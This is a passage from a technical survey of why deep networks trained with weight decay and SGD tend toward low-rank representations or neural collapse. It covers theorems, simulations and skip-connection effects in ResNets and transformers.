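The first coefficient, $R^{(0)}$, is the limit in the inequality above. The second, $R^{(1)}$, measures how irregular the function is. If the Jacobian at some input has rank $R^{(0)}$ and nonzero singular values $\sigma_i$, then $R^{(1)}$ is at least $2\sum_i\log\sigma_i$. For linear functions, the two coefficients match the rank and the logarithms in the expansion of the Schatten sum.

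Suppose $m$ training outputs are spread over a $k$-dimensional region. A rank-1 function must fit them all with a single curve, and the shortest such curve has length of order $m^{1-1/k}$. The function must therefore be steep somewhere, which makes $R^{(1)}$ grow at least like $2(1-1/k)\log m$. For $k=2$ and 50,000 examples, this is about 10.8. Reducing the rank from 2 to 1 saves about $N$. If we ignore constants, the global optimum can therefore keep the true rank only in networks of up to about eleven layers.

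This argument does not apply directly to classification. One-hot labels take only $K$ values, so a curve through them does not get longer as the number of examples grows.

In much deeper networks, however, gradient descent also seems to avoid ranks that are too low. Jacot reports never having seen it fit the data with a rank below the true one, possibly because such minima are narrow. Gradient descent is unstable where the curvature of the loss exceeds 2 divided by the learning rate, and the curvature at rank-1 fits grows as a power of $m$ unless their norm is well above the minimum needed. The proof does not cover ranks between 1 and the true rank.

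Learned ranks are often too high, and greater depth seems to reduce them. On synthetic data with a true rank of 2, the rank of the middle weight matrix fell in steps as Jacot added layers. With more than 25 layers, training failed and all the weights went to zero.

The same work proves a bound on the weights in such networks. Suppose that a network with $N$ layers has total squared norm at most $kN+c$, and that its Jacobian at some input has rank $k$, with nonzero singular values $\sigma_i$. Then the squared distances from each weight matrix to the nearest matrix with $k$ singular values of 1 and the rest 0 add up to at most $c-2\sum_i\log\sigma_i$ over all layers. If this bound is 10 and there are 100 layers, the average squared distance is at most 0.1. The bound holds even if the network is not at an optimum, as long as its norm is small enough.

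Low-rank weights do not guarantee low-rank features, because small errors in the weights can matter if the features are very large. Jacot rules this out by limiting how sensitive the output is to changes in the weights, a condition that training with a large learning rate can enforce. Most layers then have approximately $k$-dimensional features. The same pattern had already appeared in the 2022 experiments, in a 13-layer network trained on a rank-4 function with 50 inputs and 50 outputs. Its middle layers had features of rank about 4 and passed them on almost unchanged.

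### Low rank from mini-batches

In practice, networks usually train with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each gradient from a small random batch of examples. Galanti, Gupte and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the Implicit Bias of Regularized SGD in Rank Minimization*, use this to limit the rank of the weights without any assumption about the data, the number of classes or optimality. With learning rate $\eta$ and a penalty of $\lambda\|W\|_F^2$, one update is

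$$W_{t+1}=(1-2\eta\lambda)W_t-\eta G_t,$$

where $G_t$ is the average gradient of a batch of $b$ examples. In a fully connected layer, each example contributes a matrix of rank at most 1, so $G_t$ has rank at most $b$. Going back $s$ updates gives

$$W_T=(1-2\eta\lambda)^s\,W_{T-s}-\eta\sum_{j=1}^{s}(1-2\eta\lambda)^{j-1}G_{T-j}.$$

The sum has rank at most $bs$, and the contribution of the older weights shrinks exponentially with $s$. Weight decay thus gradually erases everything except recent updates. If the norm of the weights settles down, the normalised weight matrix late in training is within a distance $\epsilon$ of a matrix with rank at most

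$$r=\frac{p\,b\,\log(2/\epsilon)}{2\eta\lambda}.$$

Here $p$ is 1 for a fully connected layer. For a convolutional layer, which applies the same weights at many positions in an image, $p$ is the number of those positions.

For realistic settings the bound is usually far larger than the layer width. These are the values for a fully connected layer:

| Batch size $b$ | Learning rate $\eta$ | Weight decay $\lambda$ | Distance $\epsilon$ | Bound on the rank |
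|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.1 | 0.0005 | 0.1 | 3,800,000 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.0005 | 0.1 | 30,000 |
| 6 | 0.1 | 0.008 | 0.1 | 11,200 |
| 6 | 0.1 | 0.008 | 0.3 | 7,100 |

Galanti and colleagues trained a network 10,000 units wide with the batch size, learning rate and weight decay from the last two rows. They describe their bound as generally loose but note that it does not grow with the size of the network.

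It is loose because it counts every gradient as a new set of directions. In the first row, the weights retain about 30,000 updates, or 77 passes through a dataset of 50,000 images, so the same images contribute many times, often with similar gradients. The theorem of Zangrando and colleagues accounts for this overlap. When the features cluster by class, thousands of gradients share about $K$ directions.

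The bound still predicts that smaller batches, higher learning rates and stronger weight decay will lower the rank. Galanti and colleagues tested this by training ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 500 epochs (passes through the data), changing one setting at a time. They measured rank as the number of singular values larger than a thousandth of the largest one, averaged over the weight matrices. All three changes lowered the rank. Without weight decay, batch size had little effect. They found similar trends in other architectures, including a small vision transformer.

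These experiments do not show that the limited rank of each batch gradient is the cause. With a fixed number of epochs, smaller batches also mean more updates and therefore more total weight decay. In one of the settings, $\eta=0.001$ and $\lambda=0.006$, weight decay over sixty epochs would shrink the initial random weights to 11% of their size with batches of 16, but only to 75% with batches of 128. Since the initial weights have full rank, this difference alone could change the measured rank.

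The effect of batch size also looks smaller in the singular values themselves than in the counts. In most layers, the singular values split into a group of large values and a group of small ones, and the number in each group hardly depended on batch size. Smaller batches mainly widened the gap between the groups, which can push small singular values below the threshold.

For two-layer networks trained with squared error, *Towards Better Generalization* (2024) gives a much tighter limit. It proves that mini-batch SGD with weight decay brings the weight matrix close to rank 2, with an error that depends on the batch size, the weight decay and the batch gradient.

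### Jumps to lower rank

Mini-batch noise can also move a network from one minimum to another. Wang and Jacot (2023), in *Implicit bias of SGD in L2-regularized linear DNNs*, studied this in matrix completion with weight decay and at least three linear factors. In this setting, the loss has local minima of different ranks, and ordinary gradient descent can get stuck in one whose rank is too high. They proved that SGD can always jump from such a minimum to one of lower rank, but cannot jump back if the learning rate and weight decay are small enough.

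Once a singular value is small enough, it cannot grow back if it is the product of three or more equal factors $w$. With $N$ factors, fitting the data increases each factor at a rate proportional to $w^{N-1}$, as under gradient flow, while weight decay shrinks it at a rate proportional to $w$. For $N \geq 3$ and small enough $w$, weight decay is stronger, even if a larger singular value would improve the fit. With two factors, both rates are proportional to $w$, so a small singular value can grow again.

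SGD can jump to rank $r$ when it draws entries from only $r$ columns of the matrix for long enough that weight decay shrinks the weights for the other columns almost to zero. The proof guarantees only a tiny probability of such a jump, on the order of $10^{-15}$ in a run of about fifty steps for a $2\times2$ matrix with $\lambda=0.1$ and a learning rate of 0.2.

In experiments, jumps were much more frequent. Wang and Jacot used the matrix

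$$\begin{pmatrix}1&x\\ \epsilon&1\end{pmatrix},$$

where $x$ is unknown and only $x=1/\epsilon$ gives rank 1. With three factors, $\epsilon=0.25$ and the settings above, SGD jumped to rank 1 after about 2,000 steps. Such strong weight decay prevents a good fit, so they also continued training from different points with weaker weight decay and a lower learning rate. Continuations from before the jump ended at rank 2, while those from after it recovered the missing entry. Depth made jumps more likely. With $\epsilon=0.1$, none of five networks with three factors jumped within 5,000 steps, but all five with four factors did.

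Wang and Jacot expect a similar effect in classification when a long run of updates happens to include only a few classes. If training continued indefinitely, the rank would eventually fall to 1 or 0, which is too low for a linear classifier with more than two classes. This may take an extremely long time, however. The proof also requires SGD to draw each example independently. In practice, training usually goes through the whole dataset in shuffled order, so every class appears in every epoch and long runs without some of the classes cannot occur.

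## Why training often still ends in neural collapse

Depth, weight decay and mini-batch noise all push networks towards low rank, yet trained image classifiers often end close to neural collapse. Skip connections, which many of these networks have, may be part of the reason. But the deep UFM has none, and gradient descent on it still often ends in collapse, even when solutions with a lower loss exist. Researchers have offered several explanations, some more complete than others.

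### A local minimum

Gradient descent follows the local slope and never compares distant solutions, so it can stop at collapse if no small change to the weights lowers the loss. Garrod and Keating studied this for linear layers, cross-entropy and weight decay. Under collapse, the correct logit exceeds every other logit by the same gap $\alpha$, and the gradient is zero when

$$\lambda\,n^{1/(L+1)}=\frac{\alpha^{(L-1)/(L+1)}}{K-1+e^{\alpha}}.$$

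For $L\ge2$, the right-hand side rises from zero to a single peak and then falls back towards zero, so two values of $\alpha$ satisfy the equation when weight decay is weak. The smaller value gives a solution close to all-zero weights, while the larger grows without bound as $\lambda$ goes to zero. Garrod and Keating proved that, for small enough $\lambda$, the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) has no negative eigenvalues at the larger $\alpha$. The loss therefore doesn't curve downward in any direction there, so collapse is either a local minimum or a degenerate saddle, and gradient descent has difficulty leaving either. With a single weight matrix, by contrast, gradient descent can get stuck only at the global optimum.

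The stability threshold for Hadamard starts shows how weak the weight decay has to be. Weight decay shrinks all the balanced singular values at the same relative rate, so it does not change which of them gain on the others. The threshold therefore carries over, and collapse is stable if

$$\alpha>K\,\frac{L-1}{L+1}.$$

Calculating the second derivatives directly gives the same boundary for any $K\ge4$. With ten classes, $L=2$ and five examples per class, the boundary is at a gap of 3.3, or $\lambda\approx0.024$. Garrod and Keating used $\lambda=2^{-10}\approx0.001$ for these settings, which gives a gap of 7.0, well inside the stable range.

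Garrod and colleagues proved a similar result without weight decay. In the margin problem, collapse is a local optimum even when it is not the global one. Under collapse, every logit gap is exactly 1, the smallest value the problem allows. Widening any gap by a small amount increases the Schatten sum in proportion to the change. The only changes that keep every gap the same add the same constant to all of an example's logits, and these cannot reduce any singular value. A path from collapse to a better low-rank arrangement must therefore first make the objective worse.

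The local optimality of collapse explains why training can stay there, but not why it gets there, because low-rank arrangements can also be local optima. With ten classes, $L=3$, five examples per class and layers 100 units wide, Garrod and colleagues obtained one solution with an effective rank of 8.9, close to 9 for collapse, and another with 4.3.

### More ways to realise collapse

Many different sets of weights produce the same logits. In a balanced linear model, a logit matrix of rank $r$ determines the singular values of every factor, but not which $r$-dimensional subspace of the $d$-dimensional hidden space each layer uses. Specifying such a subspace takes $r(d-r)$ numbers, so a plane through the origin in three-dimensional space takes two.

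There are $L$ of these choices, one for each hidden space between neighbouring factors. Collapse has rank $K-1$ and equal singular values, so Garrod and Keating count

$$D_{\text{collapse}}=L\,(K-1)(d-K+1)$$

dimensions. A rival of rank $r$ has between $L(rd-r^2)$ and $L\big(rd-\tfrac12r(r+1)\big)$ dimensions. The lower figure applies when all its nonzero singular values are equal and the higher one when they all differ, because the individual directions then matter as well as the subspace. For ten classes, the comparison with the paired arrangement of rank 5 is:

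| Width $d$ | Collapse, dimensions per hidden space | Paired arrangement | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 25 | 0.36 |
| 14 | 45 | 45 | 1.00 |
| 70 | 549 | 325 | 1.69 |
| 1,000 | 8,919 | 4,975 | 1.79 |

Garrod and Keating proved that for $2\le r<K-1$ this ratio is below 1 at $d=K$, rises with the width and tends to $(K-1)/r$, which is 1.8 here. They suggest that wide networks end in collapse more often because collapse takes up more of the loss surface.

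This argument is heuristic, because the dimension of a set of minima does not determine how many starting points lead to it. For example, a line of minima at the bottom of a narrow groove can be reached from fewer starting points than a single minimum at the bottom of a wide bowl. Garrod and Keating acknowledge that low-rank solutions still appear when the ratio is above 1, and they leave a rigorous link between dimension and training outcomes to future work.

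The Hadamard starts give a further reason for doubt, because the equations for their singular values do not contain the width. Networks 16 and 16,000 units wide will end in the same arrangement if their singular values start out the same, even though their dimension counts differ enormously. Width must therefore affect the outcome in some other way, and the most obvious candidate is the starting values.

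### Weak weight decay

As weight decay gets weaker, collapse costs less compared with its rivals. Both losses go to zero, and so does the difference between them. For $L=2$, ten classes and five examples per class, the lowest losses that collapse and the paired arrangement can reach are:

| Weight decay $\lambda$ | Loss of collapse | Loss of paired arrangement | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
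| $2^{-10}$ | 0.0907 | 0.0800 | 0.0107 | 0.88 |
| $2^{-14}$ | 0.0069 | 0.0061 | 0.0008 | 0.88 |

However, the paired arrangement keeps its relative advantage in the limit, where the ratio of the losses is $\frac{K}{2(K-1)}2^{2/(L+1)}$, or 0.88 for these settings.

Garrod and Keating also asked whether training might favor collapse because it is flatter. They measured flatness by the Frobenius, spectral or trace norm of the Hessian. As $\lambda$ goes to zero, the Hessian norms of both solutions shrink in proportion to $\lambda\log(1/\lambda)$, and their ratio tends to a constant that depends on which norm is used. For the trace norm and the settings in the table, the constant is about 0.94. The two solutions are then almost equally flat, so flatness alone does not explain why training would prefer collapse.

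A small difference in loss does not explain it either, because the minimum that gradient descent reaches is not determined by comparing losses. Weight decay has a more direct effect early in training. As in matrix completion, it can eliminate small singular values when there are three or more factors. Stronger weight decay raises the threshold for elimination, so fewer directions survive. With weaker weight decay, more directions survive, which makes a high-rank outcome possible but does not make the singular values equal.

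### The first movement of a wide network

At large width, random starting weights push the singular values towards equality. Garrod and colleagues proved this for gradient flow without weight decay. Every factor starts as $\epsilon$ times a random matrix whose entries are independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance $1/d$. The logits then change at the rate

$$\frac{dZ}{dt}=\sum_{l=0}^{L}A_{l+1}A_{l+1}^\top\,(Y-P)\,H_l^\top H_l.$$

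Here $P$ contains the softmax outputs, $A_{l+1}=W_L\cdots W_{l+1}$ is the product of the matrices after factor $l$, and $H_l$ contains the features that enter it. $A_{L+1}$ and $H_0$ are identity matrices.

At the start of training, when the logits are near zero, every class has a probability of about $1/K$, so the error matrix $Y-P$ is close to the simplex matrix $S$ with each column repeated $n$ times. The random matrices on either side of it also become simple at large width. A random vector of $d$ such entries has a length close to 1, and the inner product of two independent ones is typically about $1/\sqrt d$, which is 0.1 for a width of 100 and 0.01 for a width of 10,000. Hence $H_1^\top H_1$ is close to $\epsilon^2$ times the identity, with all its eigenvalues nearly equal. Multiplying by another wide random matrix nearly preserves lengths and angles, so the same holds for longer products,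 although each additional layer adds some error.

Each of the $L+1$ terms is therefore close to $\epsilon^{2L}$ times the error matrix. In the joint limit of large width and small $\epsilon$,

$$\frac{dZ}{dt}(0)\ \to\ (L+1)\,\epsilon^{2L}\,S\otimes\mathbf 1_n^\top,$$

where $\otimes\,\mathbf 1_n^\top$ repeats each column $n$ times. The starting logits are random and do not resemble a simplex, but their entries are only about $\epsilon^{L+1}/\sqrt d$ in size. In a wide network, the movement towards the simplex soon outweighs them.

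Garrod and colleagues checked this with ten classes, $L=3$, five examples per class and $\epsilon=0.01$, using five runs per width. They measured the squared distance from the simplex after scaling both matrices to norm 1. The logits' initial movement was closer to the simplex in wider networks, and so were the logits once their norm had grown tenfold. The effective rank at the end of training also increased with width.

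This initial alignment works against the tendency of larger singular values to outgrow smaller ones. Nearly equal singular values separate slowly. If training leaves the neighbourhood of zero before they have separated much, the effective rank is still high when training reaches the region where collapse is stable.

How far they separate also depends on how small they are at the start. For $L=3$ and singular values near zero, the earlier growth equation gives:

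| Initial ratio of two singular values | After the larger grows 100-fold | After it grows 10,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 1.10 | 2.2 |
| 1.10 | 2.2 | 35 |

A smaller start therefore needs a wider network to keep the singular values close together. The theorem takes both limits without giving rates, so it does not determine how wide a network must be for a given $\epsilon$. It also assumes that the initial features of different examples are independent. In a real network, similar images usually have similar features even before training, which could make some initial singular values larger.

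Of the explanations so far, this one best accounts for the effect of width because it identifies something that changes during training. However, the proof covers only the first instant of training, not where training ends.

### Simulations with different widths and penalties

Two groups varied the width and the weight decay in the deep UFM and found the same trends:

| | Súkeník and colleagues | Garrod and Keating |
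|---|---|---|
| Loss and layers | squared error, ReLU | cross-entropy, linear |
| Varying the width | $K=10$, $L=4$, 5 runs | $K=10$, $L=2$, 10 runs |
| Greater width | collapse more likely | collapse more likely, higher rank |
| Varying weight decay | $K=15$, $L=4$, 5 runs | $K=10$, $L=2$, 10 runs |
| Weaker weight decay | higher average rank | collapse tends to be more likely, higher rank |

Garrod and Keating used five examples per class and a learning rate of 0.5. At their standard settings, a width of 70 and $\lambda=2^{-10}$, some runs reached collapse and others reached the paired arrangement. Collapse was unlikely in narrow networks. Many solutions mixed the two arrangements, with some classes in pairs and the others in a smaller simplex, and had ranks between 5 and 9.

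In the squared-error model, very strong weight decay always prevented collapse, while very weak weight decay only sometimes led to it. Súkeník and colleagues also found that higher learning rates favoured low rank. None of the theorems above explains the effect of the learning rate, because they concern either the loss surface or gradient flow.

With so few runs, the trends are more reliable than the individual probabilities. If five of ten runs end in collapse, for example, the true probability could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.8. The agreement between the two models is stronger evidence, since they differ in loss function, depth and activation functions.

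A wider model can end with a higher training loss because gradient descent becomes more likely to end in collapse, which has a higher loss than the low-rank solutions. Extra width never raises the lowest achievable loss, since a wide network can copy a narrow one and set the remaining weights to zero. Súkeník and colleagues conclude that, in the infinite-width limit of the deep UFM, training does not find the global optimum.

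The wider model is not necessarily a worse classifier. In the cross-entropy example with $\lambda=2^{-10}$, collapse and the paired arrangement both classify every training example correctly. Collapse has a loss of 0.091, of which 0.083 is the weight-decay penalty. The paired arrangement's loss is 0.011 lower, mostly because its penalty is smaller.

### A theorem for whole networks

All of these results treat the features as free variables. Jacot, Súkeník and colleagues (2024), in *Wide Neural Networks Trained with Weight Decay Provably Exhibit Neural Collapse*, instead study complete networks that end with at least two linear layers. They show that examples of the same class have nearly identical last-layer features if the training error is low and the linear layers are approximately balanced. They also prove that gradient descent with weight decay meets both conditions when the first layer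 is wide.

Two linear layers are needed because the balance condition relates neighbouring weight matrices. If $W_L^\top W_L=W_{L-1}W_{L-1}^\top$, the features that $W_{L-1}$ produces contain no component that $W_L$ would set to zero, so two examples with the same logits must have the same last-layer features. When training error is low, the logits within each class are almost equal, so the features are too.

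To prove that class means are orthogonal, Jacot and colleagues also require the features that enter the linear part to be well conditioned, meaning that the ratio $\kappa$ of their largest to their smallest relevant singular value is bounded. They prove this bound for solutions that are nearly optimal or that remain stable at large learning rates, but width alone does not guarantee the full geometry.

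A simple case shows why $\kappa$ matters. Suppose $m$ balanced linear layers map the class means exactly to the one-hot labels. For the class means that enter the last weight matrix, the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest is then $\kappa^{1/m}$. A ratio of 1 would mean that these class means are orthogonal and equal in length. For the ten-class graph solution, the singular values after the last ReLU are 3, 2 and 1, so $\kappa=3$ and the ratio is 3 with one linear layer, 1.73 with two and 1.25 with five.

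The theorem is consistent with the low-rank results for squared error. After its last ReLU, the graph solution reaches the rank $K$ that linear layers need to fit the one-hot labels. Its low-rank features are in the earlier ReLU layers, where the theorem does not require orthogonal class means. The class means in its last hidden layer are not orthogonal, but the model in which this solution has a lower loss than collapse ends with only one linear layer.

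With cross-entropy, however, low-rank logits can classify every example correctly, so fitting the labels does not force the linear layers to have rank $K$. Garrod and Keating say that Jacot and colleagues study an architecture similar to theirs, but that the theorem does not address low-rank bias or collapse in earlier layers. A wide network could therefore have identical features within each class, as the first part of the theorem describes, and still have class means that span fewer than $K-1$ dimensions.

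## Networks with skip connections

In a plain network, every layer adds a weight penalty for each direition it passes on, and this repeated penalty causes the low-rank bias. A skip connection removes most of the penalty by adding a layer's input to its output. The layer then computes $x+f(x)$ instead of $f(x)$, so it passes its features on unchanged when all its weights are zero.

### What depth costs

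Suppose that a network has to multiply a single number by $e^a$. In a plain chain of $L$ equal weights, each weight is $e^{a/L}$, and their squares add up to $Le^{2a/L}$, or about $L+2a$ in a long chain. With skip connections, each layer multiplies by $1+x$. The condition $(1+x)^L=e^a$ then gives $x\approx a/L$, so the squares add up to about $L(a/L)^2=a^2/L$. For $a=2$, which means multiplying by 7.4, the totals are:

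| Layers $L$ | Plain chain | With skip connections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.6 | 40.8 |
| 10 | 14.9 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 104 | 0.041 |
| 1,000 | 1,004 | 0.0040 |

In a long plain chain, most of the squared norm of the weights goes toward passing the number on, since every weight has to be close to 1 even if $a=0$. For the same reason, a plain layer that copies $r$-dimensional features needs a squared norm of $r$. With ten classes, this is 9 per copying layer under collapse and 5 in the paired arrangement. With skip connections, it is 0 in both cases.

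Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers*, point out that skip connections make collapse optimal again in the deep UFM. The deep model can have the same optimal features and final weights as the single-layer version, with every other matrix set to zero.

This argument requires features of fixed length. If their length can change, small residual weights do better than zero weights, because enlarging the features lowers the loss in proportion to the weights, while the penalty grows only with their squares. The networks that Súkeník and colleagues study fix the length with LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of a feature vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. A normalized vector with $d$ entries always has length $\sqrt d$.

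### A theorem for ResNets and transformers

Their main theorem covers complete networks with $L$ residual blocks and real inputs, trained with cross-entropy or squared error. If each block has one weight matrix and the strength of weight decay does not depend on $L$, the last-layer features and the final weights at every global optimum approach neural collapse as $L$ grows. The theorem assumes that the classes are the same size, the training inputs are all different, and the features are at least four units wide. Weight decay does not apply to the biases or to the embedding, which is the first matrix applied to the inputs.

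The theorem also holds for transformers, which use attention to combine information from different tokens (words or parts of words), if the same text always has the same label. This assumption is reasonable for classifying film reviews but not for language pretraining, where one text can continue in many ways.

The proof splits the loss into two parts. The first depends only on the final weights and the last-layer features, and it cannot fall below the optimal value of an unconstrained features model with features of length $\sqrt d$, which is attained by neural collapse. The second is the penalty on the earlier blocks, so it is enough to show that this penalty can become arbitrarily small.

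Súkeník and colleagues construct a network whose blocks form groups. Each group moves one training example along a smooth path towards its target, while the ReLUs leave the other examples in place. Further groups then bring each class closer to its final position. As in the scalar example, dividing a path into more steps lowers its penalty, and the total penalty falls roughly as $1/L$.

The distance from collapse shrinks roughly like $1/\sqrt L$, where $L$ is the number of blocks, so getting ten times closer takes about a hundred times as many blocks. With 50,000 examples, features 64 units wide and weight decay of 0.005, the construction's penalty bound falls to 0.01 only with more than $10^{13}$ blocks, which is far from practical. The true optimum probably needs far fewer, because a block can move many examples at once.

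Any fixed number of layers at the end of the network also approaches collapse. The proof does not extend to a fixed fraction of the layers, such as the last tenth.

### Two weight matrices per block

Standard blocks have two weight matrices and compute $x+W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1x)$. In the scalar example, a block with two equal weights $w$ multiplies its input by $1+w^2$, so $L$ blocks need $w^2\approx a/L$ to multiply the input by $e^a$ in total. The squares of all $2L$ weights then add up to about $2a$, however deep the network is. For $a=2$, the sum is 4.43 with ten blocks and 4.04 with a hundred, and it never falls below 4.

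Near collapse, this difference determines where the optimum lies. Moving the features by a small distance $\epsilon$ adds a penalty proportional to $\epsilon$, but removing an error of size $\epsilon$ reduces the loss only in proportion to $\epsilon^2$. Suppose that the excess loss is $\epsilon^2$ and the penalty is 0.1 per unit of distance. Closing the last gap of 0.05 would then add 0.005 to the penalty and reduce the loss by only 0.0025, so the features are not fully collapsed at the optimum.

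For two-matrix blocks, the theorem requires weight decay on the blocks to fall faster than $1/\log L$ while weight decay on the final matrix stays constant. Weakening both together is not enough, because that also shrinks the benefit of reaching exact collapse.

The case of standard blocks with constant weight decay remains open. Súkeník and colleagues argue that the optimum does not approach exact collapse for every dataset, but they do not determine how far from collapse it stays or whether its class means have lower rank.

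### Experiments with up to 34 blocks

To see whether gradient descent follows the same trend, Súkeník and colleagues trained ResNets and transformers with 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 21 and 34 blocks. They used MNIST and CIFAR-10 for images and IMDB film reviews for text. They gave every network features 64 units wide and trained it for 5,000 epochs on cross-entropy, with five random seeds per setting. Weight decay was 0.005 for blocks with one matrix and $0.005/L$ for blocks with two.

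In these settings, the last layer came closer to collapse as the number of blocks grew. For ResNets, the measures fell roughly as a power of the depth, the form the theory predicts. In a separate test on MNIST, networks with two matrices per block, trained with a constant weight decay of 0.0025, showed almost no change with depth.

One measure compares the inner products of the final weights with those of a simplex. With ten classes, it is 0 under collapse and 0.67 for the paired arrangement, so a steady fall is evidence against low rank as well as evidence of tighter clusters. The IMDB results cannot distinguish collapse from a low-rank arrangement, because the dataset has only two classes and a two-class simplex already has rank 1.

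Two features of the experiments weaken the comparison. The reported averages exclude runs that had not converged by the end of training. In the ResNets with two-matrix blocks, weight decay also decreased as depth increased, and weaker weight decay alone makes collapse more likely in the deep UFM.

### Low rank in infinitely deep ResNets

Skip connections do not always remove the preference for low rank. *On the inductive bias of infinite-depth ResNets and the bottleneck rank* (Boix-Adsera, 2025) calculates the smallest weights a deep linear ResNet needs to produce a given matrix. The resulting penalty lies between the nuclear norm and the rank.

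A single singular value $\sigma$ is enough to see where the two extremes come from. Let the embedding multiply by $u$, the residual layers by $e^a$, and the unembedding, the final matrix that produces the outputs, by $v$, so that $uve^a=\sigma$. With one weight per residual layer, the total penalty is proportional to

$$u^2+v^2+\rho a^2,$$

where $\rho$ is the strength of weight decay on the residual layers, relative to the two outer matrices, divided by $L$. The best $u$ and $v$ are equal, which leaves $2\sigma e^{-a}+\rho a^2$. This is smallest when $ae^a=\sigma/\rho$, and its value is then $\rho\,a(a+2)$.

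If $\rho$ is large, the residual layers do almost nothing and the penalty is close to $2\sigma$, as in a plain network with two factors. If $\rho$ is small, the embedding and unembedding shrink and the residual layers do most of the amplification. Each nonzero singular value then needs an $a$ that grows like $\log(1/\rho)$ and depends only weakly on $\sigma$, so the total penalty is nearly proportional to the rank. The table gives the penalty relative to that of $\sigma=1$:

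| $\rho$ | $\sigma=0.1$ | $\sigma=1$ | $\sigma=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 1 | 9.6 |
| 1 | 0.13 | 1 | 4.5 |
| 0.001 | 0.48 | 1 | 1.8 |
| 0.000001 | 0.69 | 1 | 1.4 |

If every matrix has the same weight decay, $\rho=1/L$. A linear ResNet with a thousand residual layers then has about the same preference for low rank as a plain network with six to eight factors. Adding depth still strengthens the preference, but extremely slowly.

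For nonlinear ResNets, Boix-Adsera bounds the limiting penalty below by the Jacobian rank and above by the bottleneck rank, as Jacot did for plain networks. The preference for low bottleneck rank depends on choosing suitable hyperparameters, including how the penalty scales with depth.

Large outputs have the same effect as a small $\rho$, because the best $a$ depends only on $\sigma/\rho$. Jacot and Kaiser (2024), in *Hamiltonian Mechanics of Feature Learning*, found a similar relation in leaky ResNets, which are nonlinear networks where each skip connection passes on slightly less than its full input. The total leakage $\tilde L$ acts like the depth of a plain network, since the weights have to replace what the skip connections lose. Without biases, an ordinary ResNet is equivalent to a leaky one whose outputs are smaller by a factor of $e^{-\tilde L}$. Making the outputs a thousand times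 larger therefore adds about 6.9 to the effective depth. Cross-entropy keeps increasing the logits during training, so the effective depth of a ResNet classifier can also increase, though only logarithmically with the size of the logits.

Jacot and Kaiser trained 50-layer leaky ResNets on a function that maps 20 inputs to 20 outputs through a five-dimensional space. With large enough leakage, the features in the middle layers had about five dimensions, while those in the first and last layers had more. Across their experiments, the number of dimensions could vary by one or two.

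### Why the two results are compatible

The theorem of Súkeník and colleagues and Boix-Adsera's result concern different properties of a network, under different assumptions:

| | Súkeník and colleagues | Boix-Adsera |
|---|---|---|
| Property | arrangement of the classes in the last layer | rank of the whole function |
| LayerNorm | yes | no |
| Outer matrices in the penalty | final matrix only | embedding and unembedding |
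| Preferred solution | neural collapse | low bottleneck rank, with suitable hyperparameters |

Like a plain ReLU network, a nonlinear network with skip connections can have a function of bottleneck rank 1 even when its last-layer class means form a simplex of rank $K-1$.

In a linear network, low bottleneck rank means low-rank logits, so the two preferences would compete. Without LayerNorm, the residual layers can amplify the features with little weight penalty, which is why low rank has an advantage in Boix-Adsera's calculation. With LayerNorm, the features that enter the final matrix always have the same length, so only that matrix can enlarge the logits. The penalty on that matrix does not depend on depth, and collapse minimises it, as in the single-layer model. Standard image ResNets use batch normalization, which rescales each unit across a batch of examples, so neither result applies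 to them directly.

### What happens when skip connections weaken

Skip connections also prevent a different loss of rank in transformers. *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* (2026) cites a 2021 theorem by Dong and colleagues that pure self-attention without skip connections approaches rank 1 doubly exponentially with depth. Attention replaces each token's features with a weighted average over several tokens, and repeated averaging makes all tokens alike. If every token attends equally to the same tokens, attention adds the same vector to each, so only the skip connection preserves the difference between two tokens. If that connection multiplies its input by $\alpha < 1$, the difference shrinks by the same factor at each layer.

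Hofmann and Mäder (2026), in *Force without transmission*, produced this collapse during training. They trained small language models with 12 or 24 blocks and about 9 or 11 million parameters. The scale $\alpha$ of the skip connections stayed at 1 for 1,500 steps and then fell to 0.02 over the next 1,500. They counted a network as collapsed when the stable rank of its last block's token features, after subtracting their average, fell below 1.5.

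All ten networks in the main study crossed this threshold. Eight stayed collapsed, and the other two, both with 12 blocks, recovered on their own within a few measurements. In a replication, all ten new networks stayed collapsed. None of these 18 collapsed networks recovered during 4,000 further steps with the weak skip connections.

This collapse differs from the low-rank bias of classifiers in both cause and effect. A low-rank arrangement of class means can separate all the classes and have a lower training loss than neural collapse. But the collapsed networks in the main study had a cross-entropy of 7.55 to 7.63, which was 1.73 to 1.94 higher than that of healthy networks and barely below the 7.64 of a model that predicts tokens only from their frequencies. Weight decay did not cause the collapse. Raising it to 10 with intact skip connections produced no collapse in six runs.

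The networks stayed collapsed because almost no gradient reached the weights that control attention. When all tokens look the same, changing where a token attends has no effect. Gradually raising $\alpha$ back to 1 restored the rank in all 18 networks, but only once $\alpha$ was at least 12 times its value when the collapse began. Their loss remained higher than that of networks that had not collapsed.

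The weakening had to be extreme for networks to cross the threshold. In calibration runs, only two of six networks crossed it with a minimum $\alpha$ of 0.03, and none did with a higher minimum. Milder weakening may still be useful. *Residual Connections Harm Generative Representation Learning* (2024) reports better features from image models whose skip connections decay with depth to between 0.6 and 0.8 of full strength, and conjectures that lower-rank features are the reason.

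Networks without attention can also lose rank before training has had much effect. Gowda and Mittal (2026), in *Representations Have Trajectories*, trained 4,084 small networks to reproduce linear functions. In 27% of the runs, and in about 42% of a subset without the residual sweeps, at least one layer had features of rank about 1 that never recovered. This failure became more common with depth. But most of the affected networks were already at rank 1 at the first measurement, so it resembles the rank loss of random networks more than a preference that develops during training. *Transforming Rank* (2026) reports that gradients at initialization similarly lose rank inside each block, and that the skip connection restores it.

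Features can still lose rank when skip connections are intact. In *Rank Collapse, Fixed Points, and the Renormalization Group Structure*, Haggi-Mani and Rish (2026) trained a six-block residual network without attention to predict masked tokens in random sequences. When each token depended only weakly on earlier ones, the effective rank of the features fell from 14.4 before the first block to 1.7 after the last. When the dependence was stronger, it stayed between about 8 and 11.

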